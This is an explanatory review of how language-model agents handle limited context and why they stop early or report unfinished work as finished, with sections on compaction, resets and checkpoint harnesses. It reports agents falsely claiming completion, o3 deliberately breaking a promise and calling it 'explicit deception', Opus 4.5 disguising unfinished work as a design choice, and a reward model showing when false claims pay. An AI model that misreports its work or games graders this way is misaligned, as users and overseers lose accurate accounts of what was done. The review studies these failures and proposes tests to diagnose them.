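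| Test | Accuracy before training | After training without worried solutions | After training on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

The judge flagged 28% of the original model's attempts at five disks and 12% after the filtered training. At seven disks the rate fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy on the Hanoi puzzles barely improved, with two more of the 30 puzzles solved at five disks and one more of the 30 at seven. The gap between the two trained copies at five disks is a clearer result, and it suggests that a model can pick up the habit from examples that express worry even when those examples reach the right answer.

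### Forecasting the tokens a task will need

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues first let five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, work without a budget on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, programming problems and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model to forecast how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible within a stated budget. The budget was in tokens, except in the warehouse, where it covered money, time and storage space.

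In all 20 combinations of model and task, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. The forecast ranges were also unreliable. On the programming problems, GPT-5.2's range contained the true figure 44.3% of the time and Opus 4.7's 30.3%, although Opus solved more of the problems.

Models were slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They also sometimes made the opposite mistake, declaring a task impossible during a run that went on to succeed. The rate of this mistake is the closest of these measures to context anxiety. It was 2.2% of estimates from such runs for Opus 4.7 and 6.6% for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between.

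These results are compatible with Cognition's, because the same model could underestimate both the tokens it needs, which would make it carry on too long, and the tokens it has left, which would make it stop too soon. They do count against the idea that models generally overestimate the length of a task. Lin and colleagues asked for forecasts outside the run, so their data do not show whether an agent acts on its estimates.

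Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to predict whether it could finish a puzzle, which raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with rewards, the ranges it predicted contained the true figure only 47% of the time. When they trained the model with rewards alone, without first showing it examples, it either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

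Some caution about the remaining room is reasonable, because a single turn can use a lot of it. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models with small windows. In 102 of 200 sessions without compaction, the session ended because the reasoning in one turn used up the rest of the window. Only two ended because the conversation had grown too long. At the last successful turn, the prompt typically took up 17,800 tokens of a 49,000-token window.

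### Compacting with room to spare

Devoto and colleagues gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their own context with summaries, along with an indicator of how full the context was. They told the models to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget, and most waited until they were close to that point.

Without this instruction, some models compacted much earlier. Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from about 84% of a 128,000-token budget to 29%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% of a 256,000-token budget to 40%. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it, its median first compaction came at 16% of a 128,000-token budget. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

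At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness compacted the context automatically. That is about seven questions on a 90-question test. GPT and Opus showed no comparable difference.

The term "context anxiety" fits this behaviour only loosely. The indicator showed the models how much room they had, so they may have compacted early without misjudging the remaining room. Compacting early can also be a good policy, since performance often declines long before the window is full.

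### Why models differ

Cognition wrote about context anxiety because of Sonnet 4.5, yet that model had one of the lowest shares of anxiety-driven failures in the Tower of Hanoi test. A model can apparently tend to rush through a long coding session without tending to refuse to write a long answer, so a score for one behaviour is a poor guide to the other.

In a March 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic confirms that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Summarising the old context did not cure this, so Anthropic's long coding runs needed fresh agents with empty contexts. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as "gone" when the company ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness.

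Neither account reports how often either model wrapped up early or explains what changed between them. The two models belong to different product lines, so the difference may not come from one being newer. The safest reading is that wrapping up early became too rare in Anthropic's own coding work to justify the extra machinery. Later Claude models may still react strongly when told they are short of context. Opus 5.5 mostly answers and stops when a harness warns it that its context is nearly full, though that warning is true.

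Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In one coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model registered how much of its token budget it had used. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes the model's reasoning at that point: "I need to be efficient."

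This is a single example, and it involves no evident mistake about the budget. Anthropic showed that artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, but it tested this on programming tasks with impossible requirements, not tasks where tokens were short. In some of those runs, the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm. If the same can happen when tokens run low, a judge that looks for worried remarks will miss some cases.

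### Penalties for long outputs

Models may learn to save tokens during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the highest reward. Long attempts are expensive, so some developers subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's training penalised overly long attempts, and they suggest this may have taught it to save tokens even when it has room left in its context window.

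In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), the rule for an agent that searches for images is:

adjusted reward = reward for the answer − λ × length of the attempt

Suppose length is the number of steps, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and λ is 0.02, so each step subtracts 0.02. Another step then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points. A final check that catches an error once in a hundred runs would lower the expected reward, so training would tend to remove it. In that experiment, a λ of 0.02 shortened the searches and left accuracy about the same, while a λ of 0.05 lowered accuracy.

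*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found a similar drawback in an agent that judges computer code. Under a constant length penalty, the agent's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports that explicit penalties made training collapse because they applied even to the tokens that a correct answer required.

These results show that length penalties can make models do less, sometimes too little, but not that the models came to believe they were short of room. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and compare how often each stops early when both have ample room. None of these papers reports such a test, and too little is public about the training of GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 to explain why they behaved differently from Kimi.

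The effect also depends on which attempts the length penalty covers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to successful attempts, so a model gains nothing by openly giving up. But if the grader cannot detect a skipped step, the attempt still counts as a success, and its shorter length helps it avoid the penalty.

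## Why agents report unfinished work as finished

An agent that stops after reviewing 90 of 120 contracts can still tell the company in its report that 30 remain. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of their incomplete reviews. Skipping work and hiding the gap are therefore separate events and may have different causes.

Smyth and colleagues cite *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) as evidence that agents trained on short interactions can end a task too soon even when they are free to continue. In that paper, prompting web-browsing agents to interact more improved their success rate. Training on short interactions or context anxiety could explain why an agent leaves 30 contracts unopened, but neither explains why it claims to have reviewed them.

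False reports of completion have three main explanations. Training may reward agents for appearing to finish. An agent's record of its own work may be wrong because a summary or a subagent's message has replaced the original evidence. Or the agent may infer from its partial progress that the whole job is done.

### How training can reward a false report

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores each attempt may be a program, another model or a person. Suppose that during training an agent is asked to review 120 contracts, opens only 90 and writes "I have reviewed all 120". A grader that sees only the report can't distinguish it from a report on a complete review. If the agent had written "I reviewed 90 of the 120", the grader would probably have given it a lower score for the incomplete work. Training on these scores would make the false claim more likely and the admission less likely.

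Smyth and colleagues propose this as a possible cause of overclaiming, but they did not test it. They cite research in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual when they were not, and in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but not correspondingly more correct.

Many training methods also give one reward for the whole run. If the agent gets full marks, training strengthens everything it did in that run, including the 90 careful readings, the decision to stop and the false claim. Scoring each step could avoid this, but only if the grader can see the steps. A grader that inspects all the tool calls can mark down a false report even if it gives only one score for the run.

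A simple model shows when a false claim pays. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the grader accepts the job as complete, *a* if the agent admits a gap, and 0 if the grader catches a false claim, which happens with probability *p*. Finishing the job properly has a cost *c*, such as a penalty for length or the risk of a visible mistake. The expected rewards are:

- finishing the work: 1 − *c*
- admitting the gap: *a*
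- claiming falsely to have finished: 1 − *p*

Suppose a grader gives 1 for work it accepts as finished, 0.3 for an admission that the work is unfinished, and 0 for a false claim of completion that it catches. If it catches one false claim in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 on average. On an easy task where doing the work carries a penalty of 0.05, finishing earns 0.95, so training favours doing the work. On a harder task with a penalty of 0.4, finishing earns only 0.6, and the false claim has the highest expected reward.

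This fits METR's finding, cited by Smyth and colleagues, that cheating is concentrated on its hardest agent tasks, though cheating includes more than false reports. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to lose track of what it has done, so the other explanations could account for the pattern too.

Raising the reward for admitting unfinished work doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the grader gave 0.95 for an admission on the harder task, the agent would do best by stopping early and saying so. For finishing the work to be the agent's best option and admitting a gap its second best, the rewards must satisfy 1 − *c* > *a* > 1 − *p*, where *c* is the effort of finishing, *a* is the reward for an admission, and *p* is the chance that the grader catches a false claim. If *c* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.5, the grader has to catch more than half of all false claims.

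A false claim of having finished is also riskier when the skipped work would have changed the result. Halstead and Westover discuss a grader that sees a model's output but not its reasoning. All else being equal, this grader gives the highest score to a model that claims to have followed the user's procedure, whether or not it did. But if the answer is wrong, a model that admits it didn't try everything may lose fewer points. In an example about finding prime factors, OpenAI's o3-mini was more likely to misdescribe its reasoning when it was told that the number was prime. By the same logic, an agent has the most to gain from falsely claiming to have read contracts when it expects them to be standard.

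### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Training could produce false reports in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is specification gaming, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, because the score measures the wrong thing. This would happen if agents skipped contracts during training, claimed to have read them all, and received full marks from a grader that could not detect the omission.

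In goal misgeneralisation, the score is correct throughout training, but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. Suppose every folder the contract agent saw in training held only five contracts. Reading them all was easy, so the agent always did it, and its claim to have done so was always true. Its behaviour in training would be the same whether it had learned to finish the work or to report finishing it, and the difference would appear only when a company gave it a folder of 120 contracts.

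A grader that checked the tool calls would correct specification gaming. It would change nothing in the five-contract case, where there are no false claims to penalise, so the developer would also need training tasks long or tedious enough that some agents skip part of the work.

### OpenAI's account of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that models "may learn" to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It also mentions deceptive text in pretraining data as another possible source. Smyth and colleagues cite the card as attributing o3's false claims to its graders, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording.

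To reduce the problem in o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed an image that the user was asking about. The new model gave deceptive answers much less often in similar tests:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
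|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of the new model's, in conversations representative of ordinary use. These results suggest that rewarding admissions reduces deception. They are weaker evidence that rewards caused the deception in the first place, because the two models differ in other ways and a reward can suppress behaviour it did not create.

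The remedy does not seem to have carried over to long reviews. The GPT-5.6 models came out after it, yet they gave a misleading report in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. One possible reason is that OpenAI's training tasks were impossible, while the OverclaimBench reviews were only tedious. Training on impossible tasks could teach a model to admit when it can't do something without teaching it to admit when it skipped work it could have done.

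Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests on real coding tasks from its employees. The misbehaviour included getting around restrictions and sometimes lying to users. The highest rate was only about a quarter of a percent, but it was measured across ordinary tasks, not just those the model had left unfinished.

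### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether training makes models sensitive to what a grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each on invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

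Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

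Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. They planted conflicting preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other authorities, although better absorption would have affected those pairs as well.

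This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on what a model expects a grader to reward. In a second test, the late version also falsified reports far more when it believed the grader rewarded completion. But neither test measured skipped steps, and safety training might have changed the results.

### Apparent success in everyday work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a broad tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He attributes it mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. His evidence comes from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult work.

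In one case, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for an operation to finish. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. The model reported that it had kept the old functions "for backward compatibility", which made the unfinished work look like a design decision.

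Greenblatt found that the models most often skipped the harder, more error-prone parts. He guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out work that might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. That would explain both why they skip these parts and why they don't report it. A general tendency to run out of time would not predict which parts they skip.

He did not count cases, and he acknowledges that his tasks were unusually hard and loosely specified. He often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before its context ran out, and suggests it may have learned to do so because training penalised long runs or cut them off. That could also explain why agents stop early, but not why they report the work as finished.

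### Lost and inherited records

An agent can also write a false report that matches everything in its context. Suppose it works through the folder up to contract 58 but skips eight contracts. The harness then compacts the context, and the summary reads "Contracts 1 to 58 reviewed". The context no longer contains the tool calls that would reveal the gaps. If the agent reviews the remaining 62, everything in its context will support reporting that it reviewed all 120.

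A main agent can pass on a subagent's false claim without having seen the work. Greenblatt reports that agents' misleading write-ups sometimes convinced other agents he had asked to review the work, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

This explanation accounts better for how a false claim spreads than for why the summary or the subagent's message was false in the first place. The model might make a summary false by accident, for instance by shortening "worked through the folder as far as contract 58" to "reviewed 58 contracts". If the error wasn't an accident, one of the other explanations has to account for it.

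An experiment by Smyth and colleagues is evidence against the explanation that agents misreport unfinished work because compaction removed the record of it. With delegation prohibited, agents had no subagents' claims to repeat, but about four fifths of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The largest folder would have filled only about 41% of the smallest context window among the six models, so compaction probably didn't remove the evidence in most of these runs.

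Claims inherited from subagents may matter more when agents do delegate. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, while undisclosed gaps rose from about 20% to 43%. Main agents may have failed to disclose gaps because they never learned about them. However, agents with subagents also missed fewer files on average, and small gaps may be easier to overlook or seem less worth mentioning.

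### Assuming that the rest is done

An agent might have accurate records but not consult them. Once its context contains reviews of dozens of similar contracts, a report that the whole review is complete is a natural continuation. The agent might also treat a list of the files in a folder as evidence that it has dealt with all of them.

Some models approved a faulty proof in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues suggest they may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. This offers some support for the idea that an agent could report a complete review by describing how such a job usually ends.

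In OverclaimBench, agents that had read very little falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly everything. If agents inferred completion from their progress, those that were nearly done should have made the false claim more often. Inference from progress is a more plausible explanation when an agent misses two contracts out of 120.

Greenblatt adds that when he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. The information was therefore still available to the model. But the question may have led the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time, so the answer doesn't show that it knew its work was incomplete when it wrote the report. The question can also suggest to the model that something is wrong. Researchers could test for this by asking the same question after complete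 runs and counting how often the model wrongly says it missed something.

Rewards for appearing to finish best fit the large overclaims that are openly contradicted. Lost records could add to these overclaims in long runs with compaction or many subagents, and mistaken assumptions could explain some of the small gaps between reported and finished work. No one has yet shown how much each contributes.

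### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could change one condition at a time in the contract review and count the false reports:

| Change | If training rewards apparent completion | If records are lost or inherited | If the agent assumes completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every tool result in the context and prohibit subagents | False reports continue | False reports largely stop | False reports continue |
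| Show the agent an accurate list of unopened contracts before it reports | False reports may continue | False reports largely stop | False reports largely stop |
| Train a copy with a grader that checks the tool calls | False reports fall | Little change | Some fall, if the copy learns to consult its records |

The delegation experiment comes close to the first test, and agents in it continued to make false reports. The second test would show whether agents misreport gaps they have just read about. However, an agent might report honestly because it takes the list of gaps as a sign that someone is checking. Researchers could test for this effect by telling some agents that the grader will see the list and others that the grader will see only the report.

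For the third test, both copies should train on the same tasks, including some long enough that agents may skip work. Researchers could then show both copies the list of unopened contracts. If the copy trained on reports alone still claimed to have finished and the other did not, the reward would be the likely cause.

Researchers need the training records to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. If the records contain false claims of completion that earned high scores, the grader was rewarding the behaviour. If every rewarded claim was true, goal misgeneralisation becomes more likely. Outside researchers rarely have these records, so developers will mostly have to run this test themselves.

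### Whether the agent intends to deceive

None of the three explanations requires an intention to deceive. Rewards can train a model to habitually claim success without any reasoning about graders or users. An agent with a false summary reports what its context contains, and an agent that assumes the rest of the work is done is mistaken.

Greenblatt attributes this behavior to rewards but doubts that the models he used were pursuing a coherent hidden goal. He suspects a mixture of learned habits and self-justifying reasoning. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies.

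Agents do sometimes deceive deliberately. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late version of o3 considered admitting that it could not finish the task honestly. It reasoned that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, so it decided to make a promise and break it. It described this plan as "explicit deception".

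## Saving progress: compaction, resets and checkpoints

An agent can report unfinished work as finished because its record of the work is wrong. Developers can lower this risk by choosing what stays in the context and saving the rest where the agent can find it again. Each method loses something different.

### What a summary leaves out

In the contract review, the harness compacts the context after 58 contracts, when it holds 160,000 tokens:

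1. The harness asks the model to summarise the work so far.
2. The model writes a summary of, say, 1,000 tokens.
3. The harness replaces the text of the 58 contracts, and the tool calls that opened them, with the summary. It keeps the original instructions.
4. The agent carries on with 16,000 tokens in its context and won't need another compaction until contract 116.

Suppose the summary reads "Contracts reviewed. Unusual clauses in 7, 19 and 33." Before compaction, the context contained a list of 120 files and the calls that opened 58 of them, so the agent could tell that 62 remained. After compaction, the context contains neither. The obvious next step after "contracts reviewed" is to write the final report, and the agent can skip the remaining 62 contracts without contradicting anything in its context.

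The original request may mention the number 120, but the agent would have to compare it with a summary that gives no number. A much better summary would be "Contracts 1 to 58 reviewed, 59 to 120 still to do", although even that would not reveal the error if the agent had skipped contract 31.

Instructions that arrive partway through a job are also at risk. In the NVIDIA study by Devoto and colleagues, the harness kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word and summarised everything else. If the company had asked after contract 20 for a list of price-increase clauses, that request would survive only if the summary included it. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) cites Shiyang Chen's *Governance Decay* as evidence that compaction can silently erase constraints.

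Compaction can help or hurt, depending on whether it removes information the agent still needs. With summaries, GLM-4.7 almost stopped giving up in the search tests by Xia and colleagues. But Mittal found a steeper decline over many steps when the harness shortened the history.

Context editing is a milder option. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes it as selectively removing stale material such as old tool results. Suppose the harness deleted each contract's text after its review but kept 200 tokens, including the call that opened the contract and the agent's notes. All 120 reviews would fit in about 39,000 tokens, and the agent could still count the contracts it had opened.

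### One entry per contract

A list kept outside the context is a more reliable record of the remaining work than a summary. Before the review starts, the agent or the harness creates a file with 120 entries, each marked "not reviewed". After reviewing each contract, the agent updates that contract's entry and adds its findings. When it opens the file after the first compaction, it finds 62 entries still marked "not reviewed". At 40 tokens per entry, the whole list is 4,800 tokens, short enough for the agent to reread often.

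A list is safer than a summary when the agent forgets something. If the agent doesn't update a contract's entry, the contract stays marked "not reviewed", and at worst the agent reads it twice. With a summary, the agent loses track of any remaining contracts it forgets to mention.

To write the list, someone has to know the steps in advance. That is easy for files in a folder but harder for the patient advocates in BABA-Bench, who often failed to work out which steps a case required. Even with a list, the agent can mark a contract as reviewed without opening it.

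A log written by the harness is harder to falsify than a list the agent keeps itself. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for long tasks, the harness records every event in a session log outside the context. The agent can fetch any part of the log, including events from before a compaction, and a new harness can resume from the last event if the old one crashes. Anthropic keeps everything because it is difficult to predict which tokens an agent will need later. In the contract review, the log would show which files the agent had opened, regardless of what it had written in its list.

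### Resets, folding and checkpoints

In a context reset, the harness ends the first agent's session after contract 58 and starts a new agent with an empty context. The new agent receives the instructions and a written hand-off listing the findings so far and the remaining contracts. It does not receive anything else from the first session, such as the first agent's discovery that older contracts put the notice period in an appendix.

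Compaction and resets are more alike than their names suggest. After a compaction, the agent is the "same agent" only in the sense that some of the old conversation carries over. Li and colleagues replace the entire history with a summary and call this a "hard reset" in a pseudocode comment.

With folding, the agent opens a temporary branch for a subtask, such as reviewing contracts 1 to 10. It reads them there and returns a short result to the main thread, and the harness removes the rest of the branch from the context. If each result takes 500 tokens, the main thread holds 21,000 tokens after all twelve batches, and the context never exceeds about 46,000. The agent's plan stays in the context throughout, and the harness removes text between batches instead of in the middle of a contract. But a result that reads "batch 4 reviewed" can hide a skipped contract, just as a subagent's report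 can.

An external checkpoint is a saved record, such as the list of 120 entries. It survives crashes, compactions and resets, but it doesn't free room in the context window by itself, so developers combine it with one of the other methods.

| Method | What stays in the context | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Instructions, a summary and sometimes the latest events | The wording of older contracts and the calls that opened them |
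| Context reset | Instructions and the hand-off | Everything the hand-off leaves out |
| Folding | Instructions, the plan and one result per finished batch | The reading done inside each batch |
| External checkpoint alone | Everything, until the window is full | Nothing at first, then whatever it did not save before the context was cleared |

### Anthropic's coding harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* combines resets with several external records. The company had found that compaction wasn't enough when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a short prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Agents often tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context midway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what the undocumented code was for.

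The other failure came later in a project, when an agent starting a new session would see that earlier agents had built some features and declare the job done. A full context window probably didn't cause this, because each new session began with no memory of the previous ones. The new agent could tell from the code what others had built, but not which features nobody had started.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write down everything the finished application needed. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's staff, give the procedure for the later sessions. Together, the two accounts describe these steps:

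1. An initializer agent expands the user's prompt into a list of features. For the claude.ai clone it wrote more than 200, each with steps for testing it and each marked as failing.
2. The initializer also creates a start-up script, a progress file and a first commit, which is a saved version of the code.
3. Each later session reads the progress file, starts the application and checks that it still works.
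4. The agent picks one feature that isn't yet passing, builds it and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts a new session with an empty context.

The feature list prevents a later agent from assuming the project is finished, because unbuilt features are still marked as failing. The agent can read what earlier agents did in the progress file, and it can return to working code in the commits if it breaks something. Prabaker and Wilson add that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a text document.

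The harness still relies on the agent to set the pass marks honestly. An agent that tries a feature in a browser has some evidence for its mark, but one reviewing contracts could change an entry without producing anything a browser could test. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic demonstrated the method only on web applications, though it expected some of the lessons to apply to scientific research and financial modelling.

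A complete list can also lock in bad decisions. According to Wilson, the initializer could list hundreds of features, and later sessions would have to carry out its mistakes. A folder of contracts avoids this problem because the files determine what belongs on the list.

### Why Anthropic dropped the resets

Anthropic added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early with compaction. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post on harness design, compaction leaves a summary in the context, while a reset clears it, which makes the agent less likely to finish early. But resets also made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed the run.

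Anthropic wrote in *Scaling Managed Agents* that the resets became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. The next harness ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker and Wilson date the change to the later move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The earlier date is more likely because Anthropic's two posts agree with each other and Cognition also saw Sonnet 4.5 hurry.

Anthropic dropped the resets but kept the external records. In the new harness, one agent expanded the user's prompt into a full specification, the agents communicated through files, and a separate evaluator tested the work. The harness's success therefore doesn't show that compaction alone would have been enough.

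With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped splitting the work into single features. Its first simplified harness left out too much and performed worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The company then removed one component at a time and checked the effect. This is a sensible procedure for anyone adopting a new model, because a component that compensates for one model's weakness may only add overhead for the next.

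### Compaction by the harness or by the model

In all the examples so far, a rule decides when to compact. Devoto and colleagues tested whether models do better when they decide for themselves. One benchmark they used, OfficeQA Pro v2, has 90 questions about the US government's receipts and spending, which an agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. The other, MLE-bench Lite, has 22 machine-learning competitions in which an agent writes and tests code.

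Devoto and colleagues tested four models on both benchmarks with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used small budgets to imitate the context pressure of very long tasks.

In one condition, the harness summarised the history when it reached 80% of the budget. In the other, the model relied on a summary tool and an indicator of how full its context was, and it received a warning near the limit. The harness archived the originals so the model could reopen them. If a request exceeded the budget, the harness dropped the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the run counted as a wrong answer.

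GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, its score on the document questions rose from 21% to 56%, or from about 19 correct answers to 50. At the same budget, Kimi K3's score rose from 41% to 43%, but it processed 41% fewer input tokens in total. At 64,000 tokens, Kimi's score rose from 52% to 57% with 11% fewer tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less, and at the smaller budgets Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than it did with automatic compaction.

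The differences shrank as budgets grew. In the machine-learning competitions, they were much smaller and appeared only at the tightest budgets, probably because those tasks needed less context.

The models used the tool very differently. GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted in 42% to 53% of tasks, and Opus in only 4%.

| Model | Typical reduction in context per compaction | Compactions whose originals the model reopened | Response to the first warning, 64,000-token budget |
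|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 times | 19% | Read the tool's instructions, then compacted (69%) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 times | 7% | Compacted straight away (49%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 times | 3% | Inspected its history first (46%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 times | 14% | Gave an answer in most cases |

The 14% figure for Opus is unreliable because the model compacted so rarely. Opus's response to the warning matters more for skipped steps. An agent that behaved this way in the contract review would receive a warning after about 58 contracts and write its report, even though it had a tool that would let it continue. Devoto and colleagues scored whether the answers were correct, not whether the model disclosed that its research was unfinished, so these early answers can't be counted as silent skips.

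GPT's large gain comes from more than better timing. The models that managed their own context could choose what to summarise and could reopen the originals, while the automatic method always kept the ten latest events. If each event were as long as one of the company's contracts, those ten would fill 25,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and the harness would have to compact again almost immediately. A less rigid automatic method might have narrowed the gap.

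Devoto and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are small, that a small budget does not reproduce everything about a long task, and that dropping old events may itself have affected the scores. They suggest that GPT may have been trained to manage its context, but they don't know how any of the four models was trained.

Editing the context also takes extra computation. A server can normally reuse its earlier processing only up to the first change in the text, so if an early passage is replaced, the server must reprocess everything after it. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that can also reuse work on the text after the change. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the prototype cut this processing by 4% to 15% per request without measurably changing accuracy.

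### Choosing a good moment

An instruction can improve a model's timing of compaction without extra training. Li and colleagues paused seven open-weight models at regular intervals and asked them whether to compact now. A short set of rules required the model to compact if it had finished a subtask and to wait if it was in the middle of one. The model had to support its decision with exact quotations from its own history.

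Without these rules, some models used the summary tool at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it. Devoto and colleagues saw the same uneven use in larger and newer models.

Compacting an agent's context at the wrong time can erase finished work. In one example, an agent needed four facts to answer a question about a mushroom. Summarizing at fixed intervals erased facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed the wrong mushroom. When the agent compacted after verifying each fact, it kept all four and answered correctly.

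Li and colleagues also followed a small model, Qwen3-4B, through 12 fixed-interval summaries per attempt on competition mathematics. Its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of these changes made the answer worse. Some changes may have come from further reasoning rather than from information lost in the summary. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, but no real harness could follow that policy because it requires the correct answer in advance.

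The largest reported gain was 18.1 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on one mathematics contest with self-timed compaction rather than none. The comparison is uneven, because the model used about 93,000 tokens per question with compaction and only 16,000 without it. Against fixed-interval summaries, which used nearly the same number of tokens as self-timed compaction, the gain was 7.4 points. Averaged over three contests, the advantage over fixed intervals ranged from 1.5 to 7.2 points, depending on the model.

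The results for search agents are more favourable. Three models scored 5 to 9 points higher with compaction than without it, and cost 30% to 70% less per question. These gains show that well-timed summaries preserve useful facts, but they don't show that summaries prevent skipped steps, because none of these tests measured whether the agent completed every required step.

### Folding finished subtasks

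Folding avoids part of the timing problem because the harness shortens the context when a subtask ends. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to open and close its own branches. The model could hold about 32,000 tokens at a time and open up to ten branches, for a total of about 327,000 tokens, which is close to the 315,000 tokens of the contract review.

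They tested it on 150 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 programming problems from SWE-Bench Verified. All the versions below started from the same model and went through reinforcement learning on the same data.

| Agent | Tokens in context at once | Search questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full history | 32,000 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Keeps its full history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
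| Summarises when full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folds, ordinary training | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds, special training | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The special training penalised the agent for filling more than half the window with its main thread, for straying from a branch's subtask and for failed tool calls. Much of folding's advantage over summaries came from these penalties. With ordinary training, folding beat summaries by only 4 points (six questions) on the search questions and 1.4 points on the programming problems. Before any training, the folding agent did worse than the same model with its full history in a long context.

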